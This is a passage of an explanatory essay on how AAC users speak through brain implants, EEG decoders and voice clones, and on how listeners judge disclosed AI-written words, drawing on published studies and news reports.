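A system from 2025 decodes tone as well. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* describes the work by Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at UC Davis with a 45-year-old man, almost certainly Harrell, who had 256 implanted electrodes. Their software reads his brain signals every 10 milliseconds and produces the sound he is trying to make, without first decoding phonemes or words. It uses a synthetic voice trained on old interviews with him.

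Because the system has no fixed vocabulary, the participant could say "hmm", "ooh" and made-up words. He could also stress one word in a sentence, turn a statement into a question, and hum notes at three pitches. He told the researchers that the output felt like his "real voice".

A system like this has no language model to swap "bills" for "pills". If the signals are ambiguous, the sound should be ambiguous too, and Ruth's carer could ask her to repeat it. The listener then has to do some of the interpreting that a language model does in the text system, and may sometimes get it wrong. The neural network still shapes the sound according to its training, so the output is not a direct record of what the speaker intended.

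The system also speaks within 10 milliseconds of the brain activity, so the user has no time to read and approve the sentence first. People who speak with their mouths don't check their sentences first either, and they correct mistakes afterwards. The user's attempt to speak is itself the deliberate act, provided that the device stays silent the rest of the time. The review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that the system suppressed unwanted speech well during coughing and while other people talked nearby, but that long-term everyday use still needs testing.

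### Scalp recordings and the noise test

Many people would prefer a device that doesn't require brain surgery, and electroencephalography (EEG) needs only electrodes on the scalp. The electrical signals recorded there are far weaker and more blurred than those inside the brain. Several research groups have still reported turning EEG into sentences, usually by feeding recordings of people reading into a large pretrained language model.

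Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested whether these models were using the recordings at all. Starting from a model by Wang and Ji, they trained one version on real EEG and another on random noise, then tested each on both. If a model scores equally well on EEG and noise, its score is no evidence that it has decoded anything.

According to a summary in the survey *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), models that had only ever received noise did about as well as those given real brain recordings. This was possible because researchers had been scoring the output with a method called teacher forcing. A language model bases each new word on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces the model's previous words with the correct ones before the model predicts the next.

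When a model is tested on Ruth's sentence "Yes, but I have to leave at nine", the evaluator gives it "Yes, but I have to leave" and asks for the next word. Any decent language model will rank "at" and "early" highly there, without any brain recording. If the model predicts "early", the evaluator counts one error, supplies "at" and asks for the next word. Because the evaluator corrects each error before the next prediction, the model can score respectably even when its input is noise. The correct words came from someone who already knew the answer, as in facilitated communication.

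Teacher forcing is a normal way to train a language model because it makes learning faster and more stable. Using it in the final test is a problem because a real user's device isn't given the correct previous word. When Jo and colleagues turned teacher forcing off, the model had to continue from its own output, as it would in use.

These scores couldn't show whether EEG contains information about language, so their result doesn't prove that it contains none. To settle the question, the survey recommends comparing every decoder with a noise baseline, scoring it with and without teacher forcing, and testing EEG-trained models on noise.

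Two years later, researchers still hadn't solved the problem. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several leading systems still need teacher forcing in their evaluations, and that without it EEG-to-text models produce nothing useful enough to assess. Teacher forcing reduces the task to picking each word when the previous one is known, and the DeWave paper openly states that its system, one of those several, uses it. In October, *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) still warned against confusing non-invasive demonstrations with ready-to-use systems that let people say anything.

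*NeuSpeech* (2024), which decodes magnetic recordings taken outside the head, lists several Dutch examples that show what failure would look like for a user. A few are perfect. In others, the output has nothing to do with the true sentence. When the true sentence was about a company celebrating its tenth anniversary with a huge party, the decoder produced one saying that the skinny drunkard dodging the bouncer had something to hide. For a sentence about a reporter interviewing a tired ballerina, it produced one about schoolchildren playing purple drums. Getting a sentence either exactly right or completely wrong suggests that the model is choosing from sentences in its training data, although a few examples can't establish that.

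A paralysed person who could not move at all would benefit most from a scalp decoder, but would also be the least able to object to a wrong sentence such as the one about the drunkard. Their family would see that the sentence was grammatical and might well try to make sense of it.

### Headlines about speaking with the mind

Neuralink is running a speech trial called VOICE. In *Clinical Trials*, the company invites people to "Communicate with your thoughts" and describes the research as "decoding words from thought". In September 2026 it released a video of Terry, the trial's third participant, who has ALS. Quintet (2026) reported in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* that he communicated by thinking words. Myle wrote in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the output used his voice from before the illness,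 and that peer-reviewed data were still pending.

Thinking a word, imagining saying it and trying to say it are different acts, and the difference matters for approval. Harrell's system responds when he tries to speak, even silently, so he can think privately without any risk of the device saying his thoughts aloud. A device that turned thoughts into speech would need a way to identify the ones its user meant to share. Neuralink may well have solved this problem, or Terry may be silently trying to speak, as Harrell does. Until the company publishes its methods and error rates, outsiders can't judge how much the language model contributes to Terry's sentences.

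Other headlines have the same fault. Live Science's *Mind-reading brain implant converts thoughts to speech almost instantly* is about a 2025 study of an implant in a paralysed woman called Ann, although the article itself mentions speech signals. Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* describes her as silently reading sentences, which the implant then spoke. Reading alone was not enough. As Ellery explains in an article for the University of California, Ann looked at a sentence and silently attempted to say it. Because she could no longer make any sound, the researchers had to generate the training audio with AI and adapt it to her voice from before her injury.

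The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* makes a different mistake by applying a test result too broadly. Its subheading correctly ties the 99 per cent to controlled tests, but its summary says that Harrell spoke for over 3,800 hours with that accuracy. He found something wrong with nearly half of his sentences, yet a family considering surgery could reasonably conclude from the summary that he has to correct one word in a hundred.

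The implant company Paradromics made a more useful claim that September. Its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had previously copied sentences that researchers chose. Paradromics (2026) announced that she had picked her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. This is a company's account of its own product, but it at least gives some information about who supplied the idea. A copy task can't, because the researchers supply both the idea and the wording.

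### Which checks would justify "the user's own words"

A decoder should be able to reproduce sentences it has never been given, without being supplied with the correct previous words. It should also stop producing fluent sentences when it receives noise, or recordings from a moment when the user was trying to say something else. If it doesn't, those sentences come from the language model. Harrell's system clearly passes the first test in its copy tasks. The scalp decoders that Jo and colleagues examined failed the noise test.

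It would also help to know how often the language model changes the outcome. Card and colleagues reported the error rate for phonemes separately from the error rate for words in the 2024 trial, so other researchers can see how accurately the system decodes brain signals without the language model. A developer could go further and count the sentences in which the language model overrode the most likely sounds, then ask the user which of those changes were right.

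Neither of these checks shows that a user can communicate something only they know. A tester could check this by adapting the blinded tests of facilitated communication. Harrell has little need for such a test because he regularly tells colleagues things they don't know, and he would notice if the device kept inventing them. The test would be more valuable for someone who has had no reliable way to communicate for years.

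Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a particular sentence is correct. Harrell can read each sentence before the device speaks it and confirm it by eye control, which doesn't depend on the speech decoder. This is the strongest reason to call the sentences he marks as correct his own. But he may lose this way of confirming them, since one of the study's reviewers pointed out that eye control often fails in late-stage ALS. He can use a brain-controlled cursor instead, but it relies on the same electrodes as the speech decoder, so a fault in them could affect both the sentence and his means of rejecting it.

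He already rates nearly every sentence, and it would help his listeners if the device showed them the rating when he wants it to. A friend who saw "roughly right" on the screen with the sentence about killer whales would know to ask about the whales, but the label "AI-generated" would not prompt that question.

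## Voice clones: when the sound is the user's and the words may not be

Casey Harrell's friends hear his decoded sentences in the voice he had before ALS, including those the language model got wrong. Hearing his voice probably makes the mistakes harder to doubt. People learn from experience that when they hear a friend's voice, the friend has chosen the words, but a voice clone will read out whatever text a person or a program gives it.

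### Recording a voice before it goes

Ruth's "Count me in!" came from message banking. The software can only play recordings back, so she had to record every phrase she would want to use.

In voice banking, a person reads out chosen words and sounds, and software uses them to build a synthetic voice that can say new sentences. Voices from older systems often sounded mechanical and unlike the speaker, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Science News podcast. Many people also start too late. Jennifer Wexton, then a member of the US Congress, tried an Apple program in late 2023, but her illness had already changed her voice too much.

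*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes VocaliD, a service for people who have never been able to speak clearly. VocaliD takes the melody and rhythm of whatever sounds a person can make and applies them to recordings of a donor with clear speech.

Voice cloning now needs much less recorded speech from the user because the model has already been trained on other people's voices. NaturalSpeech 2, an example in *When voices can be cloned*, was trained on 44,000 hours of recordings. A model learns from such data how text turns into speech in general, so a new speaker's recordings only have to show how that speaker differs. The developer can supply a short sample each time the model generates speech, or fine-tune the model on the speaker's recordings.

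Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, fine-tuning on a reading of one short story. Their 30 listeners found the fine-tuned clones harder to tell from human speech, scoring 0.27 for those and 0.51 for the others on a scale where zero means guessing.

A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026). ElevenLabs, whose software Bradford Smith's family used, suggests at least 30 minutes, as Gohsen, Libera and colleagues note in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Wexton's staff sent ElevenLabs more than an hour of her speeches and other public appearances.

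Wexton's voice clone imitates how she sounds at a podium. She told the Associated Press that it makes everything sound "like some big proclamation" and that she doesn't use it to ask her husband for the ketchup. The clone imitates her voice but not her choice of words, because imitating a person's writing takes a separate program. A device can contain either program without the other.

### Two people who speak through clones

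Wexton, a Democrat from Virginia, has progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that weakened her speech and movement. From May 2024 she gave speeches through an app with a stock voice, until ElevenLabs noticed and contacted her office. TechRadar's *A US Congresswoman lost her voice to disease* reports that her team, with her approval, supplied the recordings for a clone of her voice. The clone was ready within days, according to Michigan Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024).

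Rep. Wexton introduced her AI voice to the public in a video on 10 July, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Wexton shares video debuting new AI Voice Model*. "You may think your ears are deceiving you right now," she said in the video, and she called it her "new/old AI voice", as quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Virginia Rep. Wexton uses AI-generated voice as medical condition impacts speech*.

On 25 July she used the clone on the House floor. She tells the House, in the Congressional Record's *Disability Rights* (2024), that she now uses "this very impressive AI re-creation of my voice" for public speaking. The line comes about 500 words into the speech, after passages on Virginia law, Medicaid and health insurance. A viewer who had missed the video would have listened for several minutes before learning that the voice was a clone, but her colleagues already knew she could no longer speak like that.

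The transcript prints the speech under Wexton's name and, as with every member's speech, doesn't record who drafted it. For her interview with the Associated Press, carried in ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, she received a few questions in advance, typed her answers on an iPad, moved the text around with a stylus and pressed play. The ABC News report doesn't mention a language model. Members of Congress often read out speeches that aides have drafted, and voters still hold them responsible for what they say. Wexton disclosed the sound because it was the only new element.

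Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS, first tried conventional voice banking and found the result unnatural. He cloned his voice with ElevenLabs in June 2024. According to Kowalczuk's *Laughing through it all*, an article on the company's website, he and his wife, Maria, had agreed in advance to refuse a tracheotomy, an opening in the windpipe for a breathing tube. The operation would end his natural speech. When the time came he changed his mind, and he had the operation on 1 October 2024. Maria counted the clone among several reasons for his decision.

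About a month later, he performed stand-up at a local comedy club. He had gone back to writing jokes after he got the clone, typing them with his eyes. He can also type directions for how the clone should deliver a line, and it can laugh, whisper and sing. The delivery therefore comes partly from his directions and partly from the model.

InternetUA doesn't mention any announcement on stage. An audience watching a man who can't speak use an eye-gaze device would hardly have needed one, but they might reasonably have wanted to know whether he had written the jokes. Smith's joke about the bouquet of carrots also came out in a clone of his old voice, but Grok had written it. Nobody could tell from the two voices which man had written his own line.

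### What a familiar voice used to prove

Before cloning, a recording of Ruth's voice was good evidence that she had once said those words, even if she was joking or reading from a script. Her recording of "Count me in!" is still good evidence that she once said it, though not that she is free this Friday. If a clone says the same three words, nothing in the sound shows that she ever said, typed or saw them.

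*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) makes the general point that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without coming from that person. One of its examples is a high-school principal in Maryland who seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in an AI-generated recording. His employers put him on leave, and police guarded his home.

Wexton's colleague Don Beyer called her voice clone a good deepfake that is "not really a fake". He was right about her speech, because she chose to give it. But he knew this because he knew her and saw her there, and he could not have learned it from the audio alone.

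### Listening tests

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs software, using only two of the 32 answers each person had recorded. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning that some of the voices might be artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said "same" for every pair of real recordings of one person, for 83 per cent of the pairs that combined a person's real voice with its clone, and for 11 per cent of the pairs from two different people with similar voices.

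Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones, where guessing would have scored 50. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, so an attentive listener in a real conversation might do better, but an inattentive one could do worse.

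*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) was a much larger test of identity, with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 celebrities. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59 per cent of responses, compared with 69 per cent for two real recordings of the same person and 26 per cent for recordings of two different people. The real recordings came from different interviews, and most listeners didn't recognise the speaker. The clone's rate is far below the earlier result, but the two studies are closer when each clone's rate is compared with that study's rates for different people and for the same person. The clone falls about three quarters of the way from the first rate to the second in *VIPBench*, and about four fifths of the way in the earlier test.

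Listeners can usually tell that a stock voice is synthetic, but they usually mistake a good clone for a human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 listeners heard a mix of 40 human voices, clones made from about four minutes of speech each, and 40 invented AI voices. They judged the human voices to be human 72 per cent of the time, the clones 70 per cent and the invented voices 39 per cent. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real people a little less convincing.

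Knowing the speaker helps listeners detect a voice clone less than one might hope. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 detection studies, of which five found accuracies between 60 and 80 per cent and six found lower ones. In one of those six, participants who knew a professor's voice recognised its clone only 37 per cent of the time. In an informal test described in Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI*, a journalist fooled his mother with a clone of his voice. Listeners who know a voice do rate its clone differently from strangers, though. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* found that 47 people tended to rate clones of their own and a friend's voice as no more trustworthy or competent than the recordings, and sometimes less so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones.

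Training doesn't seem to be a quick remedy. After Yang and colleagues played listeners 12 minutes of voices labelled "human" or "AI", the listeners were barely better at telling them apart but more likely to answer "AI". That would be bad for AAC users, because even more people would take them for machines.

These experiments all test how the voice sounds. Dan knows that Ruth can't speak, so he won't mistake her clone for live speech, however good it is. But he can't tell from the sound whether she typed a sentence or picked it from a list that a model wrote, because the same synthesiser reads out both.

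### Typed and generated words in different voices

Suppose Ruth has a clone of her old voice. She types "Yes, but I have to leave at nine", and Dan hears it in the cloned voice. On another day she picks "Sure, I love our Fridays at the club", which a model wrote, and he hears that in the cloned voice too. A third time, her device reads the same generated sentence in a stock voice. The table lists what the listener should know in each case.

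| What Ruth uses | Casual talk | Medical or legal decision | Telephone call to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed words, clone | Nothing more | That she typed the words and the voice is synthetic | That the voice is synthetic, if the call depends on who she is |
| Generated words, clone | That her device suggests replies, explained once | Which words the model wrote, with the decision confirmed separately | Both facts, if the call depends on who she is or what she has decided |
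| Generated words, stock voice | The same single explanation | The same as for generated words in a clone | The source of the words, if she is deciding something |

Generated wording needs the same disclosure in a cloned voice as in a stock one, because the model contributed just as much. A label that appears only when the clone speaks would mark the sentence Ruth typed and miss the generated one in the stock voice. Failing to disclose is more serious with a clone, though. Dan might find the remark about loving Fridays a bit generic in a stock voice, but he is more likely to believe it in the voice that used to say such things to him across a table, and he may be hurt later to learn where it came from. For ordinary conversation, one explanation of how her device works should still be enough, as with Weinberg's friends.

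Rodriguez's change of mind shows what can go wrong in a medical decision. If he had been using a model trained on his old messages when his doctors asked about the operation (no report suggests that he was), it would probably have drafted a refusal, since that was the settled plan. His wife would have heard the answer she expected, in his voice, and had no reason to question it. He could have rejected the draft, but he was seriously ill and would have had to do it with his eyes.

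As with Smith and Harrell, a doctor should have the patient confirm an answer like that without the model's help. In a legal setting, the record should note the use of a voice clone even when the user typed the words. Years later, someone might hear the recording of Ruth instructing her solicitor and think it was fabricated, or think she was speaking naturally at a time when she could no longer talk. Noting both that the voice was cloned and that she typed each word protects her against both mistakes.

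On the telephone, the listener can't see Ruth's screen, eye tracker or face. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports a staged scam on seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice from a number they trusted. The cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive. Tang and Groh add that a bank's automatic voice check would probably accept a clone as the customer. Ruth may therefore get through her bank's check with her clone, but so would anyone else who had it. She should say that the voice is synthetic and prove who she is some other way.

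The announcement may prompt the other person to hang up. Kadeem, the AAC user whose bank hung up on him, would have good reason to dread opening a call with the words "computer voice". A clone may keep the other person on the line long enough to hear an explanation, and "I have ALS and I'm typing my answers" also accounts for the pauses. Whatever the law requires of synthetic audio on calls, Ruth doesn't mislead a restaurant about anything it needs to know if she orders a pizza in a cloned voice or in words she didn't write.

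### Consent and control

Wexton approved a copy of her voice, but she still has to choose what it says each time. This matters because a clone is usually an account that anyone with the password can type into. Her advisers sensibly limited access to three people and tightened security, though she has to rely on the others in the group when she isn't the one typing.

Many users need such help at home. A blog at City, University of London describes a man called Adam whose helper built him an app of common phrases in his cloned voice, such as "Can you take the dog out". The helper chose the phrases with Adam and his family, and Adam types longer messages himself. This is a kind of message banking in which he never had to say the messages aloud. A relative could just as easily add "I'm happy with the new carer" without asking him. If the app listed who had added each phrase and when, Adam could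 find and delete that phrase.

The company that runs the software also has some control over the user's voice. Tobias Weinberg spent a year refining a synthetic voice for his talks, but it changed when ElevenLabs updated its model, sometimes switching accent mid-sentence. City, University of London also notes that each conversion of text to speech uses subscription credits. ElevenLabs has given its cloning tool free to over a thousand people with speech difficulties, according to Human Progress' *Motor Neuron Diseases Took Their Voices. AI Is Bringing Them Back*. Users would still be wise to ask for notice before any change and for a way to keep the old version.

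Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics and was one of the researchers behind the 220 clones, wants voice companies to verify their customers, attach credentials to their audio and store everything they generate. The first two would make impersonation harder without burdening AAC users much. Storing everything would be far more intrusive for Ruth than for an advertiser, because if she used the clone all day, the company would hold a recording of nearly everything she said to her family and her doctor.

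Securing a user's account doesn't stop outsiders from cloning the voice themselves. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. As Barrington and colleagues recount, a magician had made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Six months later, Wexton used the same company's software to speak in Congress. Her speeches are public, so anyone could make a rough copy of her voice, and she is less able than most people to disprove a fake recording by speaking herself.

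The participants in the staged scam saw no immediate defence except a codeword agreed between relatives or friends. Ruth could use one too, if she keeps it out of her stored phrases and message history. Weinberg's personal model offered private facts that he had mentioned only once or twice. Ruth's device could likewise suggest the codeword to whoever is holding it, and the codeword would then no longer show that Ruth is the one speaking.

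A clone can also outlive the person. After Ruth's death, her family can play "Count me in!" and hear something she said, but if they type a birthday message for the clone to read, the words are theirs, even if they are sure she would have agreed. She can no longer approve anything, so no disclosure could make a new sentence hers. Some families may still find comfort in new messages, and Ruth is best placed to decide how the clone is used, while she can. She could allow only the recordings, permit new messages for particular people, or have the clone deleted. Anyone who later hears a new message should know who wrote it.

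### Why people want a clone, and why some don't

Wexton cried with joy when she first heard her voice clone. "It will never be me," she told the Associated Press, but it was "more me than I ever could have hoped". Peggy Merrill, who has ALS, reads to her grandchildren and teaches yoga with her clone, according to InternetUA, and the musician Patrick Darling uses his to perform songs. *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*, in Maclean's, is by Allen Braude, who also has ALS. Before he learned that a clone was possible, he writes, people could understand him only if he spoke very slowly.

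Bridging Voice's *Giving Tuesday* (2026), an appeal from a charity that helps people with ALS, reports 3,161 voice clones created and quotes a relative as saying, "Now I finally feel like my dad is answering me back." The remark captures what families value, though a charity will naturally choose its happiest testimonials for a fundraising page. Whether the father is really answering depends on whether he chose the words.

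Other people find clones impractical for everyday use. Wexton's two sons don't like hers because it sounds as if she is speaking at a podium. Cloning makes little sense for many AAC users, since they never had a voice to copy or lost it as children.

Weinberg stopped speaking at 15, in Argentina, and the Spanish voices on his first devices came from Mexico or Spain. "Internally, I felt like an outsider," he writes. He now gives talks in a synthetic voice that he designed from written descriptions, rather than cloned, refining it until it sounded Argentine. For the first time since losing his speech, he felt that his device's voice represented him. He and his colleagues surveyed 53 AAC users, and non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents rated their current voices lower for matching their identity. A transgender user might have plenty of old recordings but not want a voice that sounds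 like them.

People can also grow attached to a voice that was not made for them. Stephen Hawking kept his 1980s synthesiser voice long after smoother ones were available because he had come to identify with it, which had little to do with whether it resembled his natural voice. *Discussing future AAC* (Pullin, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference panel, including some members who spoke through synthesisers, that discussed what it means to own one's voice.

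Once people associate a chosen synthetic voice with its user, it can mislead them in the same way as a clone. If Ruth had spoken through one distinctive voice for 20 years, Dan would recognise her by it on the telephone and assume that she had picked the words. But Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that several members of a group often have the same voice on their devices, so Dan could hear that voice across a room and mistake a stranger for Ruth.

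## What disclosure does to listeners and speakers

Dan can't hear whether Ruth typed a sentence or picked it from a list, so somebody would have to tell him. In most experiments on written messages, people lose some trust when they admit to using AI. This loss is especially harmful to AAC users, because many listeners already doubt that the users' words are their own.

### Early experiments on suspicion

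In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people judge real Airbnb host profiles. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers rated hosts as less trustworthy when their profiles were labelled as written with an AI writing assistant. Humans had written all the profiles, so clumsy machine prose can't explain the result.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) explains that the penalty appears in mixed settings, where readers believe some texts come from AI and others don't. Jakesch's group called this the "Replicant Effect". A device that sometimes suggests sentences puts Dan in a mixed setting, because he knows AI may have written what he hears but can't tell which sentences it wrote.

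*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging programs offer. Smart replies made conversations faster and more positive, and partners felt closer to each other. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies judged that partner more harshly. A speaker can therefore suffer from suspicion without having used any AI, as happened to Tobias Weinberg, whose friend kept wondering whether Weinberg or the AI was talking.

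### What people lose by disclosing

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell by 16 per cent for a professor who graded with AI, 18 per cent for firms that used it in advertisements and 20 per cent for graphic designers, according to the university's account of the work, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Ober reports more than 5,000 participants, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* gives more than 3,000 for the same experiments.

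Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves, though *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the drop was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

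In a 2026 paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

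That is an effect size of d = 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation between the averages. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't seen the disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time. With only 94 people, the true effect could be anything from negligible to large. A second experiment of the same design produced a similar pattern.

People who saw the disclosure also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director himself as less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that people first find the use of AI odd and that this leads to the other doubts, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't establish this order. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it isn't yet clear whether it will.

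A director who has ChatGPT write a dismissal letter avoids work that he could easily have done, and that the dismissed worker might think he owed them. Ruth picks a generated sentence because spelling one out takes her most of a minute while Dan waits. A listener who understands this has much less reason to think her lazy. Doubts about authenticity may be harder to dispel, since people already tend to have them about AAC users.

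### Being found out

Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when somebody else reveals a person's AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when that person discloses it, and called such exposure "the worst possible outcome". Ober gives no figure for the extra loss.

This finding is a weaker reason to disclose than it seems. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24 (the 24 is invented). Staying silent then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below two in three. Someone who cares only about being trusted may do better to risk exposure, so the case for telling people has to rest on what they are owed.

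Unlike the warehouse director, AAC users also risk being accused of using AI for sentences they typed themselves. Even readers who know a lot about language models struggle to recognise AI-generated text, according to research reviewed in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025). If readers suspect Ruth because of her good punctuation, as some suspected Bradford Smith, she may have no easy way to prove them wrong. In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* (2026), Beth Moulam, a British AAC user, links to her post on how AAC users can prove that their words are their own.

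### Experiments with smaller losses

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how the amount of detail in a disclosure affects readers. Its 40 participants read news articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI use or a detailed account. Only the detailed account lowered trust and subscriptions. A study this small could easily have missed a small drop in either from the single line, but the result suggests that a short notice does less damage than a long one.

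Both kinds of disclosure made readers check the article's sources more often. Prompting such checks is what a notice should do in Ruth's case, though for a newspaper they may look like distrust. If Dan knows that her device sometimes writes sentences, he is more likely to respond to "Yes, I'm leaving at nine" by asking whether she means leaving home or the club.

A large 2024 experiment by Li and Yang found that labelling text as AI-generated had no significant effect, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They put the label on both human writing and AI-generated misinformation, and readers found the content about as accurate and credible as without it. But Li and Yang asked about the text, while Schilke and Reimann asked about the person behind it. *LLM or Human?* describes a study by Rae that measured both, in which readers trusted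 the quality of the text equally with and without the label but thought less of the qualifications and effort of the person who had used AI.

This division isn't perfect, since people also liked identical paintings less when they believed AI had made them. Still, it would be bad for AAC users, because Dan might believe every word about the club and yet think a little less of Ruth.

Part of the trouble may be that "AI-generated" is an imprecise description. Altay and Gilardi (2024), cited in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), found that people distrust headlines with this label, even when they are true or written by humans, because they assume AI wrote them entirely. Someone who sees the label on Ruth's screen could likewise conclude that she had no part in the sentence, when she may have supplied the idea, rejected three versions and corrected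 the fourth.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

People who use AI to write have their own reasons for not disclosing it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, changed up to 30 words in one written by GPT-3, chose one from three GPT-3 versions, and accepted one from GPT-3 without any say in it. They then indicated on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

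On average, participants leaned towards crediting the AI for all three kinds of generated postcard. But when the website let them enter any name in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for each kind, and most put their own names. This mismatch is called the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant explained, "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". The fear seems well founded, given what Schilke and Reimann found about commitment.

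Choosing from three postcards didn't make people feel significantly more ownership than taking the only one on offer. This gives reason to doubt that a menu of suggestions is enough to make the user an author. However, the postcards described a trip that nobody had taken, so participants had no message of their own to look for. Ruth usually knows what she wants to tell Dan and can recognise it when it appears.

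Draxler and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each person's own writing for half the participants and only pretended to for the rest. They found no difference between the two groups, of 15 people each, in how much participants felt the text was theirs. This is thin evidence, but it doesn't support the hope that training a model on Ruth's messages will make its sentences feel like hers.

In a second study, 96 people picked the author from a menu that included "AI", and 71 of them (74 per cent) picked AI. In the first study, the figure was 23 per cent for postcards that people had received in the same way. Other details had changed too, but the menu is probably the main reason for the difference. A device with a ready-made notice that users can add with one selection would likely lead to far more disclosure than an instruction in its manual to be open.

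The same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha, and 79 credited a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit humans more readily than AI. The gap between 71 and 79 is small, though, and the test statistic they report for it, 31.92, can't come from these counts, which give 8 at most.

### What carries over to AAC users

None of these experiments tested messages from device users. They still give good reason to expect that a label can change how people judge a speaker even when the words stay the same, and that suspicion alone can do harm. The ghostwriter studies also suggest that how easy a device makes disclosure will affect how often people disclose.

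The size of the penalty doesn't carry over to Dan and Ruth. Schilke and Reimann note that their participants judged people they hardly knew, and that established relationships may work differently. Dan has known Ruth for years and can ask her what she meant. He can also see the device, so he already knows that technology is involved in everything she says.

With strangers, the loss could be larger than for a speaking person if the label confirms a belief that the machine does the talking. It could also be smaller, because a stranger who notices an eye tracker can see why she needs help. Gavin Clifton, an author who uses a speech-generating device with AI suggestions, expects some trouble when he tells people about it. "I know what some of them hear," he writes in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*.

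A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Listeners would talk to an AAC user who types some sentences and accepts suggestions for others. One group would get no notice, another would get a single explanation at the start, and a third would see a label on each generated sentence. The researchers would ask listeners how much they trusted the speaker and who they thought had written the typed sentences. The second question matters more for AAC users, because labelling a few generated sentences may make listeners doubt many more that the user typed.

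### The fairness objection

AAC users face what AssistiveWare calls "presumptions of inauthenticity", the assumption that their words come from someone or something else. The company warns in a handout that real errors by language models do AAC users extra harm because people already make this assumption. It cites *Predictive Text*, an article by Holyfield and Williams (2025) in ASHA's magazine, on AAC users' worry about being judged unfairly. A permanent label would give people who doubt AAC users apparent evidence for their doubts.

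An "AI-generated" label at the top of the screen would also often be wrong. Weinberg wrote nearly all his messages without accepting a suggestion, so the label would have misdescribed almost everything he said.

People without disabilities use the same help and rarely mention it. Of the 96 people in the second postcard study, 81 had used word or sentence suggestions, 55 had used smart replies, and 13 sometimes had other people write texts for them. *Reframing Writing Instruction for AAC Users*, an article for American educators, argues that if other children may plan and revise their work with Grammarly or ChatGPT, doing so through a communication device is "not cheating, that's access". *Integrating AI-Enhanced AAC into the IEP*, also written for American educators, adds that pupils should select, edit and approve the suggestions so that the work still expresses what they mean.

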